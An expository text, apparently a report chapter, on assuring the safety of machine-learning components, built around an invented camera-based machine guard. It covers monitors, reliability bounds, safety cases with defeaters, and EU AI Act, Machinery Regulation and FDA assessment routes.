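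Efforts to suppress false alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of two control computers was generating the right commands for the pumps but could not transmit them. An independent device measured the low fuel level, but the warning system used its reading only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms.

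They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. More generally, they advise taking the monitored property from the safety case for the whole system, because a single component can meet its requirements while the system is in danger. In the factory, a monitor that checks whether anything has crossed the entrance while the machine is moving addresses the hazard much more directly than one that checks a component requirement, such as whether the network answers within a tenth of a second.

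### Monitors that are almost perfect

Perfection is hard to support by testing. However long a curtain works without a failure, it could have a tiny failure rate instead of none. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successes would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore work with "quasi-perfection". A channel is quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below a limit *ε* so small that nobody expects to see a failure in its lifetime. If *p*(B) is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the system's failure probability is at most

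*ε* × (1 − *p*(B)) + *p*(A) × *p*(B)

The new first term covers the case in which B is quasi-perfect but fails anyway.

One guard faces about 200 entries in 20 years. For a 99 per cent chance that the curtain handles all of them, *ε* has to be about 1 in 20,000. With the earlier figures for the network and the curtain, the bound is then about 1 in 17,000. This bound is weaker than the one for a possibly perfect curtain, but the makers can test the value of *ε* it depends on. A mechanical arm that breaks a beam every five seconds would complete 60,000 trials in about 83 hours, enough to support an *ε* of 1 in 20,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

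A quasi-perfect curtain would meet the factory's target without the network. The network matters if the curtain is not quasi-perfect, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being true. Without the network, the assessor would have to assume that such a curtain might fail every time, which would put the bound for the whole system at about 1 in 100.

### Networks with and without a simple monitor

This division of labour suits learned components well because each channel needs only the kind of evidence that engineers know how to produce for it. They can measure how often the network fails to recognise people, although they cannot prove that it recognises them. Testing can hardly show that a simple monitor's design is perfect, so the evidence for the monitor can instead be a proof that its logic meets a short specification.

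The arrangement depends on three conditions. Engineers must be able to state the danger in terms of simple sensor readings, such as an interrupted light beam. The system must have a safe state, as a factory machine does but an aircraft in flight does not. The monitor must not rely on the same sensors or task description as the network.

The first condition often fails in applications where people want to use machine learning. A light curtain, for example, would stop the machine for every pallet and remove the advantage of using a camera. A monitor for a car that has to obey stop signs would have to detect the signs that the network missed, so it would itself be a sign detector. A simple distance sensor can make the car brake before hitting an object of any kind, but it cannot recognize a sign. An input filter that blocks unfamiliar images, like the one in the runway system, doesn't solve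 this problem either, because a network can also be wrong about familiar images.

One alternative is a second complex channel, such as another network with a thermal camera. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, calculate what such a pair can support. Suppose each channel is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief falls on channels that always fail together. The bound is then

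0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,900

This narrowly misses the factory's target. After the pair has faced 2,000 demands without failing together, the bound improves to about 1 in 48,000.

The result depends heavily on the assessor's 90 per cent confidence in independence. In another example, one channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 1,000, and the target for the pair is 1 in a million. An assessor with 10 per cent doubt about independence needs 43,667 demands without a failure of the pair, while one with 1 per cent doubt needs only 1,055. For the two cameras, the assessor would have to explain why the things that hide a person from one do not also hide them from the other. Darkness can hide a person from an ordinary camera but not from a thermal camera, which does not need light. A large box in front of the person is likely to hide them from both.

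The other option is to make the network's mistakes less likely to cause injury. If the machine ran slowly enough whenever people might enter, a missed entry might cause an injury only 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10. The permitted miss rate would then rise to 1 in 1,000, which the makers could support with about 3,000 entries and no monitor.

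## A safety case for one learned component

The makers of the machine guard can collect test results, proofs, process records and risk figures, but a reviewer needs to know what each contributes. A safety case shows how each piece of evidence supports one argument. Nuclear engineers faced a simpler version of this problem before machine learning, when power stations began to buy industrial devices that contained software.

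### Adelard's three-part strategy

Manufacturers sell temperature sensors and similar devices as black boxes, and often do not develop them to nuclear standards. Sofia Guerra and Luke Hinde of Adelard, in *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, recommend examining such a device from three sides:

- Standards compliance: did the supplier design, develop and manufacture the device as the relevant standards require?
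- Behaviour: does the device have the attributes that its use demands, such as accuracy, response time and reliability?
- Vulnerabilities: what weaknesses do the hardware and software have, and can the plant mitigate or accept them?

There was reason to distrust compliance alone. Adelard had found significant weaknesses in the development of a system already certified to SIL 3, the second-highest safety integrity level. IEC 61508 also requires the same verification techniques for short and long programs, although longer programs usually contain more faults.

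Guerra and Hinde use a formula to show why this matters. If a program contains *N* faults and has run for a time *T*, then under fairly standard assumptions its mean time between failures is at least

e*T*/*N*

where e is about 2.718. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown itself during *T*, and a fault that almost never causes one does little harm. The worst case lies between them, with faults that each strike about once in *T*. With 20 faults and 10,000 hours of operation, the limit is about 1,360 hours. A program ten times as long, with 200 faults, gets only 136 hours from the same amount of operation.

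Engineers can estimate *N* by assuming that each stage of development adds faults in proportion to the length of the code, and that each review or test removes a share of them. This lets them use process evidence in a calculation, but nobody has shown that the techniques in IEC 61508 remove enough faults. The formula also does not apply to a neural network, whose mistakes are not separate defects that engineers can count and repair one by one.

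The three-part strategy transfers better because each part can guide the others. If an audit found that one person had hurriedly labelled all the guard's dim pictures, the testers would know to concentrate on dim light. Vulnerability analysis also makes someone responsible for looking for problems, unlike a compliance checklist or a list of required behaviours.

### Burton's causal model

For a learned component, the makers can organise the evidence by how a failure comes about. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a chain of causes, which for the machine guard might run as follows:

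1. The training photographs show very few kneeling people.
2. The network therefore recognises kneeling people poorly.
3. A technician kneels beside the machine.
4. The network reports that the zone is empty.
5. Nothing behind the network corrects the error, and the machine keeps moving.

Burton sorts the evidence into four categories, which bear on different parts of this chain:

| Category | Example for the machine guard | What it shows about failures |
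|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Counting missed people in 30,000 entries | How often the chain runs to its end, but not why |
| Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies | Comparing miss rates by posture; proving robustness around photographs | Which weaknesses the network has and what triggers them |
| Operation-time measures | Comparing the camera with another sensor | What share of the errors the system corrects in time |
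| Design-time measures | Adding photographs of kneeling people | Whether the makers have reduced a cause |

The categories partly overlap with the four approaches to assurance. Direct measurement is product-based, and much of the evaluation of insufficiencies is property-based. Process records show which measures the developers took at design time. Risk analysis sets the acceptance criterion that all the evidence has to meet.

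Operation-time measures make it possible to accept some errors in the network. Let *r* be the share of entries in which the network makes a certain kind of error, and *c* the diagnostic coverage, the share of those errors that the system corrects. If no entry involves two kinds of error, the remaining miss rate is

*r*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *c*₂) + …

Suppose the network briefly loses sight of a person in 1 entry in 100, and a filter that remembers recent detections corrects 99.5 per cent of these errors. That leaves 1 uncorrected error in 20,000 entries. Suppose the network also misses a kneeling person throughout 1 entry in 20,000. The filter has no earlier detection to remember, so it corrects none of these errors. The total is 1 uncorrected error in 10,000 entries, half from each kind. Only a better network or another sensor can reduce the second kind.

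Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector contains similar gaps. It lists only design-time measures for pedestrians the detector misclassifies, and only an operation-time measure for false alarms caused by changed surroundings.

Even if every measured property meets its target, the failure rate in use must still be inferred inductively. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible, partly by showing that the measured properties correlate with dangerous failures. In 2022 he found that safety engineers had published argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers had optimised individual metrics without showing that this led to acceptable safety. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still describe gaps to close before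 AI-based systems reach a level of integrity comparable to conventional systems.

### The machine guard's case in outline

The case below is invented. The factory allows only 60 trained workers into the danger zone, and all 60 take part in the test, so the case doesn't have to generalise from volunteers to other people. Each worker makes 500 staged entries, spread over several months. The case covers the network without a second channel. If the factory added a light curtain, the case would need separate claims about the curtain, and the two-channel calculation would replace the single miss rate.

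Each claim comes with its evidence, an assumption and a defeater, which here means an observation that would give a reviewer good reason to withdraw the claim.

- Top claim (risk-based): people whom the network misses suffer at most 1 injury per 10,000 machine-years. Evidence: the target and miss-rate claims, combined by multiplying entries, miss rate and chance of injury. Assumption: everyone who enters the zone passes through the camera's view. Defeater: a worker reaches in from above.
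  - Target (risk-based): the top claim holds if the network misses at most 1 entry in 10,000. Evidence: a counter that records 10 entries per machine per year, and a study of the moving parts that puts the chance of injury after a miss at 1 in 10 or less. Assumption: people will go on entering about as often. Defeater: the counter reaches 100 in a year.
  - Miss rate (product-based): the network misses at most 1 entry in 10,000 in this hall. Evidence: the eight claims indented below. Assumption: they cover every important way in which the test could mislead. Defeater: the network misses 2 of the first 1,000 real entries.
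    - Test (product-based): the network detected the person in all 30,000 test entries. Evidence: the recordings and scores. Assumption: the entries vary enough to count as separate trials. Defeater: someone rescores the recordings and finds a miss.
    - Match (product-based): the test entries resemble real ones. Evidence: a comparison with six months of recordings from the hall. Assumption: posture, light, visibility and clothing are the features that matter. Defeater: a technician walks in behind a large box.
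    - Stability (property-based): small changes in brightness do not make a detected person disappear. Evidence: formal proofs around 2,400 photographs. Assumption: rounding on the installed computer stays within the margin of the proofs. Defeater: the installed guard misses a person in a picture that a proof covers.
    - Picture (property-based): the camera delivers a clear picture whenever the machine runs. Evidence: a light meter that can stop the machine, and a daily check with a printed target. Assumption: dirt that could hide a person also blurs the target. Defeater: a cleaner finds oil on the lens just after a successful check.
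    - Timeout (property-based): the machine stops if the network gives no answer for a tenth of a second. Evidence: a proof of the timer's logic and a test with the camera unplugged. Assumption: every answer concerns a fresh picture. Defeater: the camera freezes, and the network goes on answering from the same old picture.
    - Separation (process-based): the developers did not use the test entries to build or choose the network. Evidence: access logs and records of how they divided the data. Assumption: the logs include every copy. Defeater: a test recording turns up in the training data.
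    - Labels (process-based): the test records show correctly when someone was in the zone. Evidence: times from a light beam, checked by a second person. Assumption: the beam and the camera use the same clock time. Defeater: a spot check finds a person whom the records omit.
    - Version (process-based): the installed guard is the one that the makers tested. Evidence: records of the camera model, settings and software, and a digital fingerprint of the network. Assumption: the makers can detect every change that matters. Defeater: the fingerprint in one machine differs from the one in the test report.

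The test provides the figure of 1 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence, and the other claims under the miss rate justify applying it to the hall. The proofs address only the concern that a slightly darker afternoon could invalidate the result, and they do not provide a failure rate. A process such as AMLAS would produce many of the records.

Finding the safety target for a learned component takes more work in a larger system. Dong and colleagues derive the component's requirements from a safety target for the whole system. To do this, they combine HAZOP, a systematic search for hazards, with fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

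The match claim is the weakest part of the guard's case, because the comparison with recordings covers only the features that somebody chose to compare. If technicians rarely carry large boxes, six months of recordings may not show anyone carrying one.

### A new camera

Two years later, the supplier stops making the camera. Its replacement has a sharper picture, a wider lens and automatic exposure. The makers do not change the network, but much of the case no longer applies:

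| Claim | With the new camera | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Survives | People enter as often as before, and a miss is as dangerous |
| Test | True, but no longer sufficient | All the test pictures came from the old camera |
| Match | Survives only in part | Workers move and dress as before, but their pictures look different |
| Stability | True, but largely irrelevant | The proofs cover pictures close to the old photographs |
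| Picture | Falls | The makers set the limits of the target check for the old lens |
| Timeout | Proof survives; the test needs repeating | The timer's logic is the same, but the new camera may behave differently when it fails |
| Separation and labels | Survive for the old test | New recordings will need their own records |
| Version | Falls | The installed guard is no longer the tested one |
| Miss rate and top claim | Lose their support | They depend on the test applying to the installed guard |

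A claim that has lost its supporting evidence may still be true. The network may work even better with a sharper picture, but nobody has evidence that it does.

Guerra and Hinde stress the value of recording each change with an analysis of its effects, so that engineers can decide which tests to repeat. Without such records, a supplier could change the exposure software in the same model of camera, and the factory would keep relying on a version claim that was no longer true.

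Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, provide a template for changes to autonomous systems. The developers have to argue that the agreed changes are adequate, that they will implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation has adequate arrangements for making changes. They should also compare the risk of an update with the risk of leaving the system alone. Introducing an update gradually can help when its effects are hard to predict.

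The guard's makers could start by mounting both cameras side by side, with the old one still in control. A few hundred staged entries might quickly reveal a serious problem, but to support the original miss rate they would need another 30,000 entries without a miss. They would also have to reopen the hazard analysis. Automatic exposure may take a second to adjust when someone switches on the lights, a trigger the old camera did not have. But the wider lens may show an arm reaching in from above, which would remove one of the old defeaters.

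### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

The defeaters in the outline come from Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed. Ordinary safety cases often contain steps that are only plausible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for deductive steps wherever possible, so that any doubt must be about a stated premise. It also sets a standard of "indefeasibility", which developers meet when they have searched thoroughly for reasons to doubt the case and no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision.

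*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Two misses in the first 1,000 real entries would rebut the claimed miss rate, since a network that missed exactly 1 in 10,000 would do this badly only about 1 time in 200.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the scoring program counted unreadable pictures as detections.
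- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The new camera is one, because the old test results are still correct but no longer support the claim about the installed guard.

Developers can answer a defeater with further evidence or change the system so that the defeater no longer matters. If they can do neither, someone has to accept it as a residual doubt before the system goes into use, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains. The factory could test the guard with people carrying boxes, or ban boxes from the area. It could also decide that boxes are too rare to matter, but it would then have to record that decision in the safety case.

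Lists of defeaters from other projects help with the search. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters drawn from publicly available cases, although its usefulness to practitioners is untested. Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for a camera-based sensor and possible remedies. For example, if the trials omit critical situations, testers can recreate known incidents. They list only further research as a remedy for the difficulty of comparing and combining performance metrics.

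Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, give a more systematic way to look for uncertainty. They trace it to the environment, to imperfect observations of the environment, and to the technical system. For each part of a safety case, they then ask whether its context is valid, its evidence is sound and its conclusion follows.

They also use a scale of four levels, which shows why statistics can settle only some of the doubts about the guard. The lowest level covers chance variation between entries, and the second covers the confidence limit on the miss rate. The third covers whether the evidence is complete, for example whether the 30,000 entries include enough kneeling people. The fourth covers whether the makers understand what makes a person hard to detect. More test entries of the same kind improve only the statistical confidence.

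One of Burton and Herd's remedies is to simplify the task. If a detector reacts to every obstacle instead of only to pedestrians, nobody has to define what counts as a pedestrian. The factory could likewise stop the machine for any object in the zone. This would strengthen the safety case but make the machine less useful.

### Putting a number on confidence

Developers can express their progress in resolving defeaters as a "Baconian probability", written *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number resolved and *y* is the total number in the argument. If the makers had resolved 8 of the 11 defeaters in the outline, they would write 8|11. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that confidence should rise with each resolved defeater but that the method does not define by how much. The makers could add 20 trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report 28|31, even though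 the three serious ones remained.

Adding up doubts gives a figure with a clearer meaning. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* treats the doubt in the top claim as the sum of the doubts about all the evidence, unless the theory behind a particular step is unusually strong or weak. The guard's case has nine claims that rest directly on evidence. If the makers treat the test's 5 per cent as a doubt and assign 1 per cent to each of the other eight claims, the total is 13 per cent. They could reduce the total to 5 per cent by lowering those eight doubts to 0.25 per cent each and the test's doubt to 3 per cent, which would mean extending the test to about 35,000 entries without a miss.

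The sum overstates the total doubt if several doubts have the same cause, because it counts that cause more than once. All nine of the guard's claims have to hold, so the top claim fails whether a mistake defeats one of them or three. With two separate arguments for one claim, a shared cause instead makes the combined doubt larger.

SRI applies these figures only to arguments that reviewers already consider sound, and does not use them for the overall decision. The figures help assessors track the weak parts of a case and compare the effort needed at different integrity levels. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) nevertheless presents a method that combines the probabilities differently depending on how independent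 the subclaims are.

All these calculations need somebody to supply the individual figures, largely by judgement, which is the weakness Burton and Herd point out. The 1 per cent doubts about the guard are guesses. A simpler response is to claim less. Guerra and Hinde report an experiment in which experts reviewed systems assessed at SIL 2 and, because of their uncertainty, decided to treat them as SIL 1.

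### Confirmation bias and the evidence for safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to asking people to argue that a system is safe. She thinks it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft supports her concern. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had fatally undermined the work on its safety case.

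The guard's makers could easily fall into the same habit. After 30,000 perfect test entries, they may blame a near miss on a careless technician when they should ask whether the network failed to detect him.

Supporters of Assurance 2.0 accept that the danger exists and try to build opposition into the method. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how counterclaims and counter-cases can do this. For the guard, a second team would argue as strongly as it could that the network misses more than 1 entry in 10,000. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops at which British defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

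This answers much of Leveson's objection if the challengers are independent and have a reason to succeed. Developers who choose their own defeaters can choose easy ones. Her alternative is also compatible with a safety case, since the factory can finish its hazard analysis before anyone drafts the top claim and then use the results in the case.

It is much harder to say whether safety cases reduce accidents. There is little direct evidence, and a fair comparison would have to be very large. Suppose that written cases halved the injury rate for machine guards from 2 to 1 per 10,000 machine-years. Researchers would need about 230,000 machine-years with written cases, and as many without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even then, companies that choose to write careful cases may be more careful in other ways. The evidence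 for process standards is no better, since Guerra and Hinde find no demonstrated link between compliance and the integrity that software achieves.

Measuring how well reviewers find mistakes would be easier. The factory could plant ten flaws in a copy of the guard's case, such as a test recording among the training data or a counter reading from the wrong machine, and give the copy to reviewers who had not seen the original. If they found only six, the factory would have little reason to expect them to find every flaw in the original.

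## What product regulators accept as evidence

Companies that sell products with learned components have to convince public authorities as well as their own engineers. In the EU, the AI Act sets many of the rules. Lawmakers call the Act risk-based. Its definition of risk, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition that marks recent changes, is much the same as the one safety engineers use. But the Act uses risk mainly to decide which systems need strict rules. The provider of such a system, meaning the company that develops it and puts its name on it, mostly has to supply evidence about the development process and the finished product.

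### Classification by use

A system can count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes remote facial identification. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU's product laws.

Neither test depends on how often the system fails. A network that misses 1 person in 10 and a network that misses 1 in a million belong to the same class if their makers intend them for the same use. A network's class can also change with its purpose. A camera that stops a machine when someone approaches is a safety component, but it would not be one if the factory used it only to count visitors and plan the cleaning, unless its failure could endanger somebody. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on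 AI, added this distinction in July 2026.

Classifying a system by its use lets a company know its duties before it trains a model. But the class, like an integrity level, is not evidence that failures are rare.

### The duties and the evidence behind them

The Act does not use the names of the four approaches, but most of its duties for high-risk systems fit one of them fairly well:

| Duty | What the provider has to do | Main approach |
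|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the rest is acceptable | Risk-based |
| Testing (Article 9) | Test against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Product-based |
| Data (Article 10) | Use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria | Process-based, with required properties of the data |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and declare it to users | Product-based |
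| Robustness (Article 15) | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Property-based |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Follow documented procedures for design, development and testing | Process-based |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and review experience from use | Product-based |

Article 9 comes closest to the risk analysis that engineers carry out for the machine guard. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that a provider may not market a system whose residual risk is unacceptable, and that the standard EN 18228 puts safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. European railway law sets numerical limits for certain failures, but Article 9 sets none and leaves the provider to decide what risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the tests must use "prior defined metrics and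 probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and the provider chooses those too.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also sets no numerical thresholds. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They may achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans, so a light curtain backing up the camera would help show that the guard is robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these provisions with machine-learning research and aims to help the people who write standards and benchmarks turn the legal terms into measurements.

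### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 sets out how a provider demonstrates that it has met these duties. For most uses in Annex III, it checks itself. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
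3. It verifies that the development process and the plans for monitoring match the documentation.

The documentation must contain test results, so the second step includes product-based evidence. But no outsider has to repeat a test or even read the results before the system goes on sale.

The other route involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, and monitors the quality system afterwards. VDE notes that providers of biometric systems need this route if no suitable harmonised standards or common specifications are available.

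A notified body can examine more than the documentation. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, list its powers to inspect the data, obtain further evidence, access the model and require retraining. For the machine guard, it could use these powers to discover that frames from the same entry appeared in both the training and test data.

If an AI system is part of a product such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure for that product, which then also covers the AI requirements. The Omnibus clarified that this procedure includes an assessment of the quality system. It also kept an exception for manufacturers whose product law lets them assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards. They may still do so if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

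### Later dates and missing standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Its use is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. For the AI Act, Wolny and colleagues count ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards, including data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management. These standards are supposed to supply the procedures, tests and threshold values that the law leaves out.

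They are late. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, together with the slow appointment of national authorities:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The quality management standard, prEN 18286, has circulated as a draft. VDE describes the conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, which is meant to specify the evidence notified bodies should expect for each requirement, as forthcoming. Notified bodies already approved under a product law may assess AI systems for now if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New codes will show which kinds of AI each body may assess, with separate codes for image-processing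 systems and generative AI.

As a side effect of the postponement, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company might therefore hesitate to retrain a mediocre network, because a large enough improvement would make the system subject to the whole Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

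### The machine guard under the Machinery Regulation

The machine guard comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Omnibus added machinery to the products, such as aircraft and cars, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and quality management.

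It is less clear who has to assess the guard. The Machinery Regulation always requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Wolny and colleagues take this to mean components that keep learning in use, which would exclude the guard, since its makers fix the network before they install it. Locherer and colleagues apply the rule to safety components that use machine learning, and point out that neither law explains "self-evolving behaviour".

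Even on the narrower reading, the guard is on a second list, which includes protective devices that detect people. For these, manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by following a harmonised standard that covers the product. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that harmonised machinery standards on AI are not yet available. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but those are late too. For now, the makers would probably need a notified body on either reading.

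They could then choose between three procedures, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

- Type examination (modules B and C): the notified body examines a sample guard and its documentation, and the manufacturer ensures that later units match it. This is mainly product-based and property-based.
- Full quality assurance (module H): the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system. This is mainly process-based.
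- Unit verification (module G): the notified body examines the individual guard that the manufacturer wants to sell. This is again mainly product-based and property-based.

The law treats type examination and full quality assurance as alternatives, although they support different conclusions. Type examination suits a network because every copy computes practically the same function, but the copies will be installed in different halls, and results from one hall may not hold in another. Full quality assurance approves a company's procedures, which is convenient if the company retrains often but gives less direct evidence about the version guarding a particular machine.

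### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also sorts products by risk. Many devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, much as a railway company can compare a new system with a reference system. For a new kind of device, the FDA may want a clinical study of the product itself.

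It had such a study when it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. This software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor having to interpret the image. The study enrolled 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, and 819 of them entered the main analysis:

| Patients | Number | Correct results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With more than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 87.4 per cent |
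| Without it | 621 | 556 | 89.5 per cent |

The software therefore missed about 1 patient in 8 who had the disease. With only 198 such patients, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 82 to 92 per cent. A machine guard that failed this often would be useless, but the FDA could weigh IDx-DR's misses against the benefit to people who rarely see an eye specialist. A negative result also comes with an instruction to return in 12 months, though the repeat test helps less if the software misses the same eye for the same reason.

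The study measured one version of the software. The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans to cover later improvements to the model. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance on them for AI devices two years later. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one.

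A similar plan for the machine guard might allow the makers to retrain the network with more photographs of kneeling people, for use in the same hall with the same camera. Each new version would have to detect everyone in 30,000 fresh entries, and the plan would list the risk that retraining makes the network worse at detecting people with boxes. The plan would not cover the new camera.

Such a plan also has to limit how many times the makers may try. If they produce ten versions that each miss slightly more than 1 entry in 10,000, and test each on fresh entries, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The plan should therefore require a record of every attempt.

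The AI Act allows something similar. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe planned retraining in that assessment so that it does not count as a substantial modification later. Both systems combine process and product evidence, because the authority approves a procedure in advance and relies on the maker to measure each new product correctly.

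### One quality system, many models

Wassyng and colleagues' objection to judging a product by its process also applies to certified quality systems. Under *prEN 18286*, a draft published by the Greek standards body ELOT, one quality system can cover several AI systems, and "quality" can mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Suppose the makers of the machine guard also sell a detector for forklift trucks, developed under the same approved procedures, but it misses people far more often than the guard does. Both products have the same certificate, so a regulator could not use it to detect or explain the difference.

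A buyer could use the certificate to make a statistical prediction about the next network, but only with test results for all the earlier networks, including those that failed, from comparable certified companies. Adelard's experience with a system certified to SIL 3 is a reason not to assume that those results would be good.

Regulators can reply that the Act never relies on the quality system alone, because a provider must also document the individual system and a notified body can ask for more tests. This answer is good for products that a notified body examines, but weaker for the many Annex III systems that providers assess themselves. In those cases, the same company runs the quality system, chooses the thresholds and decides whether the results are good enough. Authorities can still inspect such a system later, when people are already using it.

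The Omnibus also lets companies scale their quality systems to their size, provided they keep the rigour needed for compliance. Smaller firms may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. This seems reasonable for paperwork about the organisation, but the test of a guard cannot be reduced for a small company, because a missed entry injures a technician just as badly whatever the size of the manufacturer.

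### Assessing a property without a threshold

Suppose two companies submit person detectors for the same machine. One declares that its network misses 1 entry in 10,000, and the other declares 1 in 100. Requirements modelled on Article 15 would give a notified body no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other on accuracy, because both declarations are true and the law sets no minimum.

The notified body can use the risk analysis to find an answer. With 10 entries a year and 1 injury for every 10 misses, the second detector would allow 1 injury per 100 machine-years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerated injury rate, which the law does not specify either. The body can check that the company justified its tolerated rate and tested the detector against it, and it can reject an absurd rate. If the rate is neither absurd nor obviously safe, two competent bodies could reach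 different decisions about the same detector.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that no single number would suit every product. A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 might be too lax for a large press and needlessly strict for a machine that can only bruise a finger. European product law therefore states general goals and leaves the details to standards, which experts can revise more easily than a statute. Measurement methods are supposed to follow as well, and *Recital 74* calls on the European Commission to work with measurement authorities to encourage benchmarks. The defence is sound in principle, but it depends on standards that contain usable thresholds, or at least a method for deriving them, instead of merely telling providers to choose an appropriate value.

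Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor manufacturer ifm electronic, find that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing AI in machinery, although they have one for traditional software. They propose an assurance argument with precise, measurable claims that an assessor can examine separately, and indicators that test those claims while the system is in use. For example, an indicator for a person detector could raise an alarm when the network misses someone in five consecutive frames.

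The machine guard would need a second sensor for this, such as a light beam, to detect anyone the network missed. With 1,000 entries a year across 100 machines, a network that misses 1 entry in 100 would produce about ten detected misses in the first year. One that misses 1 in 1,000, still ten times the permitted rate, would produce about one. The indicator can reveal a badly wrong approval fairly soon, but only after people have been exposed to the danger.

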